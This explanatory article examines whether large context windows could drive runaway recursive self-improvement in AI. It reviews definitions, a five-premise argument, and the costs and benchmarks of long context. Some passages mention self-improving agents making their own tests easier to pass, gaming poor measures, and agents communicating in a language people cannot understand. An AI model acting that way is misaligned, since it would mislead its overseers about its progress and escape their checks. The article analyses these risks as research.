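# Self-improving AI systems with very large context windows: could recursive improvement run away?

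## What context windows, self-modification and recursive improvement are

Recursive self-improvement is the idea that an artificial intelligence could improve itself and, in doing so, become better at making the next improvement. The idea dates from the 1960s, but it became a practical matter in the 2020s, when AI companies began to use language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to help build their successors. Some forecasters and AI executives now think the process could run away, with each advance arriving sooner than the last. In one version of their argument, a model that could take into account enough text at once to cover months or years of its own work could learn from all of it and then rewrite its own instructions, code or training.

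### What a model keeps and what it loses

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Its behavior depends on its weights, the numbers inside the model that are set by training and normally stay fixed while people use it. Its behavior also depends on the context, which changes from one use to the next and includes the instructions, the documents and the conversation so far. The context window is the maximum number of tokens a model can process at once, including its own earlier output. A window of one million tokens holds about 750,000 words, though the usable context, the length over which the model still reasons well, is often shorter. Long contexts also use a lot of memory, because the computer stores intermediate results for every token (the KV cache).

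Suppose an editor gives a model ten edited pages from a magazine, some 4,000 words or a little over 5,000 tokens, and asks for a new article in the same style. Without being told the rules, the model picks up from the pages that the magazine writes short headlines and spells out numbers below one hundred, and it applies both rules in its draft. Researchers call this in-context learning, where a model gets better at a task from material in its context window while its weights stay the same. When the session ends, the software clears the context. In the next session the model writes long headlines again, because its weights haven't changed.

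A human writer who had worked through those pages would keep the habit. Continual learning means acquiring lasting new knowledge and skill after deployment, by any mechanism. Whether a long enough context window could provide it without changing the weights is still disputed, and much of the runaway argument depends on the answer.

### Four things a system can change about itself

The editor can make the house style last in several ways. A capable enough system could apply each of them to itself, and the term "self-modification" covers all of these cases.

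The simplest method is to keep notes. At the end of the session, the system writes the style rules into a file, and at the start of the next session it loads the file into its context. The notes last as long as the file does. The underlying model does not change, so it has to reread the rules each session, and they take up room in the context window.

A system can make a larger change by editing its scaffold, the software around the model: its prompts, tools, memory files, tests and division of tasks. For example, it might write a small program that checks each draft against the style rules and returns the failures for correction. Notes are also part of the scaffold, but a system can edit them without changing any code. Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) call the scaffold a harness in their survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They point out that both people and the system itself can inspect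 and edit it, and that such edits can accumulate indefinitely, whereas a revised draft is gone when the episode ends. These edits still leave the model's weights unchanged.

Changing the weights requires more training. The system could produce a few thousand practice articles, keep the ones that pass its checks and train on them. The underlying model would then write short headlines without needing notes. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes this route as slower but more stable, and changes to the scaffold as faster and easier to reverse. Weight changes usually last until further training overwrites them. An exception is test-time training, which adjusts the weights during use. Chen and colleagues class those changes as lasting only for a session.

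Last, the system can work on its successor. It might do AI research and devise a training method that lets the next model learn any house style from a single page. The improvement appears only in the new model and lasts as long as later generations build on it. Yampolskiy (2015) noted in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software* that "self" is a slightly odd word for such a case, because a system that replaces most of its own code is trying to create another system that pursues the same goals better.

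A system can modify itself without improving. Yampolskiy's example is a computer virus that rewrites its own code to escape detection.

### When improvement feeds on itself

A system can improve itself without getting better at making improvements. Yampolskiy gives the example of a compiler, a program that translates source code and optimizes it for speed. A programmer can run the compiler on its own source code to make it faster. In Yampolskiy's hypothetical figures, the first pass makes it 20% faster and the second 3%, and after a few more passes the gains reach zero. They stop because the faster compiler still looks for the same inefficiencies, which it has already removed.

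Self-improvement becomes recursive when a gain also raises the system's ability to make further gains. For example, a system whose progress is proportional to its current capability might add 100 points in a year when it is at 100, 200 when it is at 200, and 400 when it is at 400. Its capability doubles every year, which is exponential growth. Steady exponential growth is not runaway improvement, even when the numbers become enormous, because the doubling time stays the same.

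Faster progress means only that the doubling time has shortened. If it falls from twelve months to six and then stays at six, progress has sped up, and the reason could be AI assistance or simply more chips and staff. *When AI builds itself*, a June 2026 essay from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, reports that the length of task AI models can reliably complete has been doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months earlier. That change could be a single increase in pace or the start of a continuing acceleration. It also doesn't show how much of the speedup came from AI and how much from money and hardware.

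Runaway improvement, or an intelligence explosion, requires each doubling to take less time than the one before, without a matching rise in outside inputs. If the first doubling takes twelve months, the next six, the next three and so on, infinitely many doublings would fit within two years.

| Pattern | Months for the 1st, 2nd, 3rd and 4th doubling | Level after two years, from 100 |
|---|---|---|
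| Shrinking gains | never doubles | about 124 |
| Steady exponential growth | 12, 12, 12, 12 | 400 |
| One-time speed-up | 12, 6, 6, 6 | 800 |
| Runaway improvement | 12, 6, 3, 1.5 | no limit on paper |

The last row describes what economists call a "Type II" explosion, in which growth would become infinite in finite time. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026), a collection of dated quotations, traces the term to Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones. In their "Type I" explosion, the growth rate rises without bound but remains finite at every moment. For example, doublings that take 12, 6, 4 and 3 months (12 divided by 1, 2, 3 and 4) keep getting shorter, but their total length has no ceiling if the pattern continues. Both types would count as runaway improvement. Neither could continue forever, because computation has physical limits, so the practical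 question is how far either would accelerate before something stopped it.

Recursion alone does not determine which pattern a system follows. A gain may make the system better at finding further gains while the remaining gains become harder to find, and the outcome depends on which effect is stronger. The usual measure is the returns to research, r, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. If r is above 1, a fully automated loop can accelerate, for reasons explained with the growth equation in "When automated AI research would keep accelerating".

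### Good's argument, seed AI and the present uses of the term

The statistician I. J. Good gave the idea its classic form in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, often dated 1965). In the central passage, which Yampolskiy quotes, Good imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. His argument supports the view that such a machine could start the process, but gives no reason to think that the second redesign would come more quickly than the first. The philosopher David Chalmers later added an assumption about the size of the steps, that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He called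 this the proportionality thesis, and whether it holds is an empirical question.

In *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), Eliezer Yudkowsky described a "seed AI", built to understand and modify itself. It need not surpass humans at the outset, because it grows through its own changes. Yudkowsky called human culture "weakly" self-improving because each discovery made further discoveries easier, and knowledge grew exponentially, while the brains that produced it stayed roughly constant. In a seed AI, which he called "strongly" self-improving, discoveries would also improve the discoverer. On this account, a language model that keeps adding to its notes while its weights stay fixed looks more like human culture than a seed AI. Yudkowsky thought recursive self-improvement follows once a system has a good deal of general intelligence, and he warned against treating it as an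 easy way to get there.

By 2026, the phrase "recursive self-improvement" had come to cover much more modest things. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, used it in a policy document to mean AI development that AI itself speeds up, and wrote that there were "early signs" of it in existing systems (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*). The process is not new by that standard. In CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), an Associated Press report, the Cornell computer scientist John Thickstun says researchers have for years used one generation of models to write code for the next.

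Anthropic defines recursive self-improvement much more strictly in its essay, as a system designing and developing its own successor with full autonomy, and states that no system has reached that point. But Jack Clark, who co-wrote the essay, used the phrase in two senses in a newsletter the same month, which Cunningham excerpts. The "maximalist" version is the autonomous successor, and the "prosaic" one is a compounding speed-up in the productivity of AI companies.

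OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a matter of degree, ranging from "progress toward RSI" to "full RSI". OpenAI reports that it has an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue. This is close to a stage Yudkowsky described in 2002, in which the AI has taken over a significant portion of the work but overall progress still comes almost entirely from its programmers' creativity.

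Some writers use a stricter definition than Anthropic's. In *The Term Recursive Self-Improvement Is Often Used Incorrectly*, Lermen reserves "true RSI" for a system that understands its own workings and alters them directly. His example is a model that finds its working memory too small for research and enlarges it. Lermen argues that an AI researcher might well recognize the same shortcoming in a model it could not see into, without knowing how to fix it. By this definition, a laboratory staffed entirely by AI researchers would not qualify if they had to study their successors from the outside, as human researchers do now.

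The same facts about OpenAI and Anthropic in September 2026 count as recursive self-improvement under one company's broad wording but fall well short of the other's definition. Readers can therefore learn almost nothing about doubling times from an announcement that it "has begun". METR (2026), an organization that tests the capabilities of advanced AI models, found people using the term for any feedback at all, for feedback strong enough to produce faster-than-exponential growth, and for full autonomy. Its researchers and their co-authors stopped using it as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether it is enough for "self-sustaining acceleration".

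Chen and colleagues instead distinguish bounded self-refinement from open-ended recursive self-improvement by the evaluator, meaning whatever determines that one version is better than another, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. In bounded self-refinement, the system improves against a fixed evaluator outside itself. The magazine system that revises its drafts until they pass the editor's checks is bounded because the checks can't drive further improvement once every draft passes. In open-ended recursive self-improvement, the system also changes the criteria or machinery of improvement, with no fixed outside standard. A magazine system that rewrote the style checks as well as the drafts would be beginning to do this, and it might end up producing prose that passed its own checks but didn't satisfy any reader.

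The need for an outside judge dates back decades. EURISKO, a program Douglas Lenat built in the early 1980s, could modify its own problem-solving rules. But according to Ren and colleagues, it depended heavily on its user to interpret the output and throw out unproductive rules.

Chen and colleagues sorted 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 by what the system improves and who checks the result. A person may review every change, audit the outcomes of an automatic check, or play no part. Nearly all the papers concern bounded self-refinement, mostly with a person auditing. Only 139 deal with systems that carry out AI research, compared with 393 on improvement during deployment and 340 on self-training. These counts cover only published research and may be a poor guide to the most advanced work, because outsiders see only what the leading companies choose to release. The sample also favors recent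 papers, and a single annotator checked the classification.

The survey's dividing line differs from Anthropic's. If a system built its successor with no human help, and the successor then had to pass a fixed set of tests written by people, this would be recursive self-improvement by Anthropic's definition but still bounded self-refinement by the survey's.

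## The argument from longer context to runaway improvement, premise by premise

Neither of those definitions explains how a system might become able to build a better successor, or why the one after that would arrive sooner. One proposed explanation starts with memory. In its strongest form, the argument has five premises:

1. Usable context will grow until it holds months or years of work.
2. Learning from material in the context can do much of what training does.
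3. The system can turn what it has learned into changes to its own scaffold, its weights or its successor.
4. Each gain makes later gains easier by more than the remaining gains grow harder.
5. Compute, experiment time and the need for human judgement do not hold the loop back.

If all five premises hold, the result is runaway improvement. Under premises 1 and 2, the system gains experience, and under premise 3 it can apply that experience to itself. Premise 4 adds the acceleration and fills the gap in Good's argument. Premise 5 matters because a system could know exactly how to improve itself and still have to wait for chips. The argument is a reconstruction from claims by different people, most of whom defend only part of it.

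### How much work fits in a context window

In an essay written after the release of GPT-5, the research group Epoch AI estimated how much experience a context window could hold. The amount depends heavily on the form in which the system records it.

One option is to record the screen. Epoch assumes two screenshots a second at about 250 tokens each, or 500 tokens a second. At that rate, a window of one million tokens fills up in a little over half an hour. A window of ten billion tokens can hold 231 days of recording around the clock, which Epoch rounds to eight months. If the system recorded only eight hours a day, five days a week, the same window could cover more than two and a half years.

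Text takes up far less room. Epoch supposes that a person reads 30,000 tokens a day, about three research papers, and thinks for six hours at the speed of speech, or 125 words a minute. The thinking adds 45,000 words, or 60,000 tokens. Epoch rounds the total up to 100,000 tokens a day and multiplies by twelve months of thirty days, which gives about 35 million tokens a year. Counting only 250 working days would give 25 million.

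| Window (tokens) | Nonstop screen recording | Reading and thinking as text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 33 minutes | 10 days |
| 10 million | 5.6 hours | 100 days |
| 35 million | 19 hours | about a year |
| 10 billion | about 8 months | about 280 years |

An eight-hour day comes to 14.4 million tokens as a recording and 100,000 as text, a 144-fold difference. Both figures are rough because, as Epoch notes, a screen full of text may need more than 250 tokens per image, and people can often think faster than they talk.

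At the text rate, premise 1 looks close to being met. Some models already have windows of a million tokens, and a year of text needs only 35 times as much. Epoch estimates that context lengths have been growing 30-fold a year, so at that pace windows would be long enough in little more than a year. But a text log leaves out whatever the worker never put into words, including a lot of skill. Epoch accepts that text summaries lose information and suggests some remedies. A model could use its idle hours to process the day's record and connect it with what it already knows, or it could store experience in a trained KV cache, which might hold more detail than a summary. The arithmetic above also covers only how much text fits in the window, not how much of it the model can use.

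Epoch's essay supports premises 1 and 2, with reservations. It is relevant to premise 3 because long contexts would also help companies train models on tasks that last weeks or months. It doesn't argue that the resulting gains would compound (premise 4).

### A research agent that learns from its failures

A hypothetical example shows how memory could lead to self-improvement. Suppose an AI agent is assigned to make small language models train faster. It tests each change to the training code for ten minutes and, if the result looks promising, runs a full ten-hour test. It tries 20 ideas a day, and the record of each one, including the code, the results and the agent's reasoning, takes 20,000 tokens.

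A window of one million tokens holds 50 of these experiment records, or two and a half days of work. After that, the oldest records drop out, and the agent eventually tries a failed idea again. With a usable context of 40 million tokens, it can keep the records of all 2,000 experiments from its first hundred days (premise 1).

The agent now stops repeating its failures. Even an agent with a short window could avoid exact repeats by searching a log file. It is harder to see that a new idea will probably fail for the same reason as thirty old ones that look different. A human researcher develops this judgement over years, but the model has to learn it from the record with its weights unchanged (premise 2). For example, it might work out that many changes speed up the first ten minutes of training but slow down everything after that.

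The agent then rewrites its own test procedure. The new trial lasts forty minutes and catches most of these false starts. This avoids many ten-hour runs, so the agent makes useful findings twice as fast (premise 3). Only the scaffold has changed, but the agent now has a better procedure for finding improvements, so this is already recursive self-improvement.

One doubling of speed is not yet acceleration. The agent needed 100 days of findings to make the first rewrite. A second rewrite that doubles its speed again will take 50 days if it needs the same number of findings, but 150 days if it needs three times as many. In the second case, progress will have slowed even though the agent is twice as fast. Progress accelerates only if each doubling requires less than twice as many findings as the one before (premise 4). There is some reason to doubt this, since an agent that starts with its most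 common mistake has probably made the easiest correction first.

Two other limits are outside the agent. The full tests still take ten hours each, on chips that other projects also need. Someone has to check that the new procedure picks better ideas, because an agent that writes its own tests could make them easier to pass. The loop runs away only if neither limit holds it back (premise 5).

Premises 1 and 5 are also in tension. Long memory is most valuable for long projects, but a company testing whether a new method helps with month-long projects may have to wait a month for each result. Epoch quotes the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, who points out that researchers can run some experiments in parallel but often need the results of one set before they can choose the next. He calls this "the strongest case for long timelines".

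### What follows if only some premises hold

If only premises 1 and 2 hold, the system gets better at a job the longer it does it. This would be valuable. Epoch considers the lack of continual learning one of the biggest obstacles to the practical use of AI, and a company could load the same year of experience into thousands of copies of a model. But the research agent would only become an experienced researcher. It would know more about training small models but would still test its ideas in the same way, so nothing would speed up its progress.

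Adding premise 3 gives recursive self-improvement but does not establish its pace. The agent might double its speed once and then find little else to fix, like Yampolskiy's compiler. Systems that improve parts of the process while people run the rest would also count. For example, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in an October 2026 interview, summarized in Big Technology's *Far from RSI?*, that "RSI loops" already work alongside Google's researchers in various parts of model development, but that the industry is "pretty far from the end state of RSI".

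If premise 4 also holds and only premise 5 fails, improvement accelerates until some resource runs short, and then can go no faster than the supply of that resource grows. Chips are an obvious candidate. Pichai said that Google's computing capacity in 2026 reflected decisions he had made in 2024, and that everyone in the industry was short of capacity. He also thought some scarcity was healthy because it pushes researchers toward more efficient methods, so a chip shortage might slow the loop without stopping it.

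Some of the work may also resist automation. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (2026) gives the example of negotiating for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitized, and concludes that a self-improving AI would probably face speed limits, at least at first. Even if everything else were automated, progress would still be limited by how fast people could do such tasks.

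### What Eric Schmidt has said

Eric Schmidt, who led Google from 2001 to 2011, has discussed both very long context and recursive self-improvement in interviews, but mostly as separate subjects, so he is not a clear source for the whole argument.

In Noema's *Mapping AI's Rapid Advance*, an interview from the Biden years, he said that three developments would together change the world very quickly: context windows of unlimited length, agents, and "text to action", by which he meant software that a system writes on request. Long windows interested him because a system could use its own answer as input for generating the next step. He expected this to produce 1,000-step recipes for problems in medicine and climate science within five years. That requires long chains of reasoning, which is less demanding than remembering a year of work.

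His description of agents comes closer to premise 2. He gave the example of an agent that reads all of chemistry, tests hypotheses in a laboratory and adds the results to what it knows, though he didn't specify whether the new knowledge would be stored in the context or in the weights. Premise 3 requires text to action, but he was talking about programs for users and didn't mention systems that rewrite themselves. The danger he described in combining the three developments was that agents would cooperate in a language people couldn't understand.

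Later in the interview, in an answer about China, Schmidt called recursive self-improvement a long-term threat in which a model "runs on its own through chain of thought reasoning" and keeps getting smarter. He had earlier said that long context windows make step-by-step reasoning possible, and this is the only link he gave between long windows and self-improvement. He gave no reason to think that each gain would make the next one easier (premise 4).

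The "San Francisco consensus" is Schmidt's name for what he says people in the city's AI industry believe. RealClearBooks' *AI and the Myth of the Machine* (2026) quotes the version he gave in Washington in April 2025, in which artificial general intelligence arrives within three to five years and can then extend its own abilities without human input. In a December 2025 essay quoted by Wladawsky-Berger (2026), he listed three shared beliefs, none of them about context windows: that ever-larger models will keep bringing rapid progress, that superintelligence is perhaps two to five years away, and that the benefits will be unprecedented.

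Schmidt explained the mechanism most fully at a conference in March 2026, according to a transcript from The Singju Post (2026). In his example, a company with a thousand AI researchers switches on an AI research agent and then runs as many copies as its electricity supply allows, perhaps a million. The agents use clear test scores to tell whether they have made progress. He assumes premise 3 and much of premise 5, with electricity as the main limit and test scores in place of human judgement. But a million extra researchers could produce only a one-time speed-up. Premise 4 would rule that out, but Schmidt didn't argue for it.

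He also doesn't fully share the consensus. In July 2025 he estimated that the transformation was about six years away, while the people he was describing expected it in roughly three, according to the organizers' summary in RAISE Summit's *AI and the Genesis of a New Epoch*. At the March 2026 conference, he said recursive self-improvement was "not happening yet". He had spent the previous week reviewing work on it and found that laboratory tests succeeded only in limited cases that were "kind of demos".

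Some of Schmidt's other remarks seem to contradict this because he uses "self-improvement" for different things. *AI won't need to take orders from humans soon* (Mukherjee, 2025) quotes him as saying that computers "are now doing self-improvement". In the unofficial transcript *Eric Schmidt, CEO of Relativity Space*, he applies the term "recursive self improvement" to AI companies whose models write 10 to 20% of their research code. *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt Warns AI Could Think For Itself* (Brown and Rudavsky, 2025) reports that he told a Harvard audience in December 2025 that it was "not true today", but there he meant a system that learns on its own without anyone telling it to. Mukherjee also reports a third use, in which an AI proposes candidates, a robotic laboratory tests them and the results go back to the AI. That resembles the research agent, but if the laboratory is studying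 biology, the loop improves the system's knowledge of biology and may not improve its ability to do AI research.

Schmidt also expects regulation, which premise 5 leaves out, to slow self-improvement. In an earlier Harvard talk, which Nikola excerpts on the Effective Altruism Forum, he said that most people in the industry who had thought about the question expected "a very serious regulatory response" once recursive self-improvement began.

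### Whether the loop needs long context at all

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects superintelligence by 2030 and doesn't think models must first learn the way people do. He called continual learning "a huge bottleneck" in the subtitle of a June 2025 essay, and in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) he still holds that models lack basic learning abilities and are worse than humans at almost everything. But he argues that AI research, like mathematics, offers many results that a computer can check, such as how well a model predicts text it has never seen. Models could therefore become very good at AI research while remaining poor at most other jobs. He thinks they could then make as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6, and that this year's work would produce systems with general, human-like abilities.

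Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race* (2026) describes the optimists' scenario in the same order. AI automates coding and AI research, generates its own training material, and only then develops a learning method as efficient as a human's. In this scenario, the loop can start without the ability in premise 2 and produces it later.

Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, objects that defining a good measure is most of the work. A system that optimizes a poor measure learns to game it, and people then have to make costly repairs. Patel replies that good measures exist, including how quickly a model masters an unfamiliar video game, and that methods invented for one task have often worked on many others. His reply is fairly persuasive about the measures he names, but people chose those measures, so it doesn't show that a system could choose its own. The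 start-up Recursive Superintelligence intends to build a system that writes its own benchmarks as well as its own code. GV, an investor in the company, describes this plan in *Recursive Superintelligence* but gives no results so far.

Someone who gave each of the five premises a 70% chance, assuming the ones before it were true, would give the whole argument about a 17% chance. They could still think runaway improvement is more likely than that, because it could also happen by a second route that doesn't need premises 1 and 2. Both routes need premises 4 and 5, however. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), Naam estimates that the self-improvement loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger just to sustain itself. If he is right, even perfect recall of years of work would not be enough unless it made the loop several times stronger.

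Forecasters disagree about how likely an intelligence explosion is, though less than the tone of the debate might suggest. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance of one before 2029 that produces AI more competent than any human expert, while Daniel Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Both think the risk is high enough that governments need a plan for it.

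## How much text a model can hold, and how much of it the model can use

For long context to start the loop, models would have to make good use of far more text than they can take in now. A year of reading and thinking comes to about 35 million tokens by Epoch's estimate, while most leading models accept about one million. The computation and memory a model needs grow quickly as its window gets longer. Models also tend to make more mistakes as their input grows, even when all of it fits in the window.

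### Why long inputs take so much computation

Language models relate the words of a text to one another through a mechanism called attention. For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. In the sentence "Maria sent Tom the draft and he read it", the model compares the query for "it" with the key of every token so far. The key for "draft" should match well. The model then averages the values of all these tokens, giving more weight to the better matches, so information about the draft becomes part of the model's representation of "it".

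The model compares each token with itself and every token before it, so a text of n tokens takes n(n + 1)/2 comparisons, or about n²/2. That is roughly 500,000 comparisons for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million, so a thousand times as much text takes a million times as many comparisons. The model repeats them in every layer, and within each layer in several parallel "heads" that pick up different relationships. FlashAttention, a widely used way of organizing the calculation, saves memory by not storing the full table of comparisons, but it doesn't reduce their number.

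The rest of the model's work takes the same amount of computation for every token, and in short texts it accounts for most of the total. Meta's Llama 3 70B, for example, has 70 billion weights and 80 layers. By the standard way of counting operations, attention in a model of that design takes as much computation as everything else combined at about 100,000 tokens, and about nine times as much at one million. Reading ten billion tokens, the eight months of screen recording in Epoch's example, would take around 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations, about 20 times as many as training the same model on 15 trillion tokens.

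Writing works a little differently because the model produces one token at a time. The keys and values of earlier tokens don't change, so the computer can store them and compare only the new token's query with the stored keys. The number of comparisons in each head therefore grows in proportion to the preceding text, from about a thousand for a token that follows a thousand others to about a million for one that follows a million.

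### The memory that a long context takes up

The stored keys and values make up the KV cache. For a standard design, its size is:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 key-value heads and a head dimension of 128, which is the length of each key and each value. Each number usually takes 2 bytes, so the cache takes 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 327,680 bytes, or about 328 kilobytes, per token. The first 2 is there because the computer stores both a key and a value. A token of English text is about four characters long, so the cache takes up about 80,000 times as much space as the text.

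This design already saves memory because its 64 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values. With a separate set for each head, the cache would take 2.6 megabytes a token. Other designs save more. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024, compresses each layer's keys and values into a single list of 576 numbers, or about 70 kilobytes a token across its 61 layers. Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear uses full attention in only one layer out of four, which cuts the cache by about three quarters. Storing each number in one byte instead of two also halves the cache, with some loss of precision.

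| Context | Cache at 328 KB a token | Cache at 70 KB a token |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | 328 gigabytes | 70 gigabytes |
| 35 million (a year of text) | 11.5 terabytes | 2.5 terabytes |
| 10 billion (8 months of screen recording) | 3.3 petabytes | 0.7 petabytes |

A rack of 72 Nvidia GB300 chips has about 20 terabytes of fast memory. For a single user, a year of text would fill more than half of that in the Llama design and about an eighth in DeepSeek's. Months of screen recording, at ten billion tokens, would take more than 160 racks in the Llama design or 35 in DeepSeek's. Holding a year of text in memory is therefore expensive but possible, while holding months of screen recording is far from practical for now.

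Google DeepMind built a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro with a window of 10 million tokens but, according to Epoch AI, chose not to release it because it cost too much to run. This fits the view of Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that longer context is an engineering problem.

### The windows on offer in late 2026

| Developer | Models | Window (tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 1,050,000 |
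| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Haiku 5.5 | 1 million |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon, Argon, Carbon | 1,048,576 |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 500,000 |

OpenAI's model page, *GPT-6 Astra*, divides the model's window into at most 922,000 tokens of input and 128,000 of output. OpenAI has since launched GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*. The Claude figures are for chat and come from Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* The window can depend on the product. For example, Haiku 5.5 gets only 500,000 tokens in Claude Cowork. The Gemini 4 figures come from a third-party guide by AI Toolbox (2026) and match the limit that Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, lists for the Gemini 3 models. Gemini app users without a paid plan get 32,000 tokens.

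According to AI Toolbox, Grok 4.7 has a smaller context window than some older Grok models, which hold a million tokens. AIgazine reported in late 2025 that Grok 4.1 Fast had a window of 2 million tokens, but xAI withdrew that model from its developer service in May 2026.

Filling these windows can be costly. OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens for GPT-6 Astra and doubles the rate for the whole request if it contains more than 272,000 input tokens. A prompt of 900,000 tokens therefore costs $18, or $1.80 if it is still cached. An agent sends a new request each time it uses a tool, so 500 steps with that much cached context would cost $900 for input alone. Other models are cheaper. In June 2026, *LLM Context Window Comparison (2026)*, by the software vendor Morph, put the price of filling a million-token window at $0.14 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and $10 for Claude Fable 5. That gap partly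 reflects differences in the models' sizes and the companies' profit margins.

### Growth since 2023

OpenAI's first GPT model could take in 512 tokens in 2018, and GPT-4 eventually reached 128,000, as Rickard recounts in *The Context Length Observation*. Epoch AI estimated 30-fold annual growth from models released between May 2023 and June 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 10-fold to 50-fold. It fitted a line through the models whose windows were among the ten longest when they came out. The data included few models from mid-2023, so this group included Llama 2, with 4,000 tokens, even though Claude 2 already had 100,000. This low starting point makes growth look faster.

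The longest window in Epoch's data grew more slowly, at about 14-fold a year, from 100,000 tokens for Claude 2 in July 2023 to 10 million for Meta's Llama 4 Scout in April 2025. Without Scout, the longest window would have stayed at the 2 million tokens Gemini 1.5 Pro reached in May 2024.

The 30-fold pace hasn't continued. It would have turned a window of one million tokens in June 2025 into more than 100 million by November 2026. Instead, Google's competitors caught up with the million tokens it had offered since February 2024. Anthropic's flagship Opus line first reached that length in February 2026, as The Decoder reported. OpenAI, which had offered it with GPT-4.1 and then gone back to shorter windows, returned to it in March. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) called this a "natural pause" in the race. Google had said that Gemini 2.5 Pro would get 2 million tokens, but the finished model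 stayed at one million, according to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026).

Latent.Space's *Context Drought*, a newsletter from March 2026, put the growth of context windows over the previous two years at just under tenfold, much slower than improvements in the models' cost, speed and quality. Dwarkesh Patel said in February 2026 that growth had largely stalled since 2023. The record supports him, except that early 2024 is a better date for the stall because the jump to a million tokens came then.

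The amount of text a window holds can shrink while its advertised length in tokens stays the same. With Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic changed how its models divide text into tokens, and AI Toolbox estimates that a million of the new tokens hold about 555,000 words instead of the usual 750,000.

At the growth rate in *Context Drought*, context windows would take about three years to be able to hold a year of text, rather than the roughly one year that 30-fold growth implied. At the pace of the past year, they might never get there. But the pause could also end suddenly, since Google had a 10-million-token version working more than two years ago and held it back only because of cost.

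### How well models use a long input

The advertised length of a window is only the amount of text the software accepts. The simplest way to test whether a model can use that text is to hide one sentence in a long document and ask for it. Models get nearly perfect scores on this "needle in a haystack" test, but Hong, Troynikov and Huber (2025) found in *Context Rot* that these scores were misleading. They gave 18 models simple tasks, such as copying out a series of repeated words, and varied only the length of the input. Performance became less reliable as the input grew, often in uneven and surprising ways. Their employer, Chroma, has a commercial interest in this result because it works on retrieval software, which companies use to keep inputs short. But Anthropic's guide for developers, *Context windows*, also warns that accuracy and recall decline as the number of tokens grows, and it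 too calls the problem "context rot".

Epoch used two tests, one of understanding stories and one of retrieving passages, to estimate the input length at which each model's accuracy falls to 80%. The estimate was 464 tokens for Llama 4 Scout, which has a 10-million-token window, and about 877,000 tokens for the June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. For the best models, this length had grown by a factor of more than 250 in nine months, which suggests that usable context was growing faster than the windows.

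The individual figures are uncertain, however. Two releases of Gemini 2.5 Pro with the same version date, March 25, had values of about 122,500 and 13,600 tokens, a ninefold difference. The story test also stopped at 192,000 tokens, so the highest values depend partly on extrapolation.

A harder retrieval test, MRCR v2, uses passages that are easy to confuse. In the eight-needle version, a long conversation might contain eight requests for a poem about the sea among many other writing tasks. At the end, the model has to reproduce the sixth poem, so it must keep track of the order of the poems. In Epoch's data, even the leading Gemini model scored above 80% on this version only at 8,000 tokens. Scores have since risen a great deal, though not steadily.

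| Model | Shorter input | Longest input |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 77% at 128,000 | 26.3% at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 91.9% at 256,000 | 78.3% at 1 million |
| Claude Opus 4.7 (2026) | 59.2% at 256,000 | 32.2% at 1 million |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) | 91.5% at 256,000–512,000 | 73.8% at 512,000–1 million |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 100% at 256,000–512,000 | 96.3% at 512,000–1 million |

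These are the developers' own results. R&D World reports the Gemini scores, the technology site All Things How takes the Claude scores from Anthropic's documentation, and the GPT scores come from the launch announcement for OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The scores are not strictly comparable because OpenAI reports them for a range of lengths and Anthropic for a single length.

The drop from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.7 happened even though the newer model was better at programming. Opus 4.7 solved 87.6% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, compared with 80.8% for Opus 4.6. So a more capable model doesn't necessarily have a longer usable context.

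GPT-6 Astra's scores led the programmer Simon Willison to suggest that OpenAI might have overcome a long-standing weakness of language models. That may be true for retrieval up to a million tokens, but a year of text is 35 times as long, and an agent learning from a year of work has to do more than find the right passage.

OpenAI's GraphWalks test comes closer to that kind of reasoning. It fills the context with a long list of links in a network and asks which points lead directly to a given point, or which points lie a certain number of steps away. To answer the second question, a model has to find one set of links, use the result to find the next, and so on. CodingFleet (2026), a software vendor, lists GPT-5.5's scores at a million tokens as 58.5% on direct links and 45.4% on the multi-step questions. The same model scored 74.0% on MRCR for inputs of 512,000 to a million tokens. Opus 4.6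 scored 72.0% on direct links. These scores predate GPT-6 Astra. Opper's *GPT-6 Astra* lists that model at 81% on a different test of long-context reasoning, still well below its retrieval scores.

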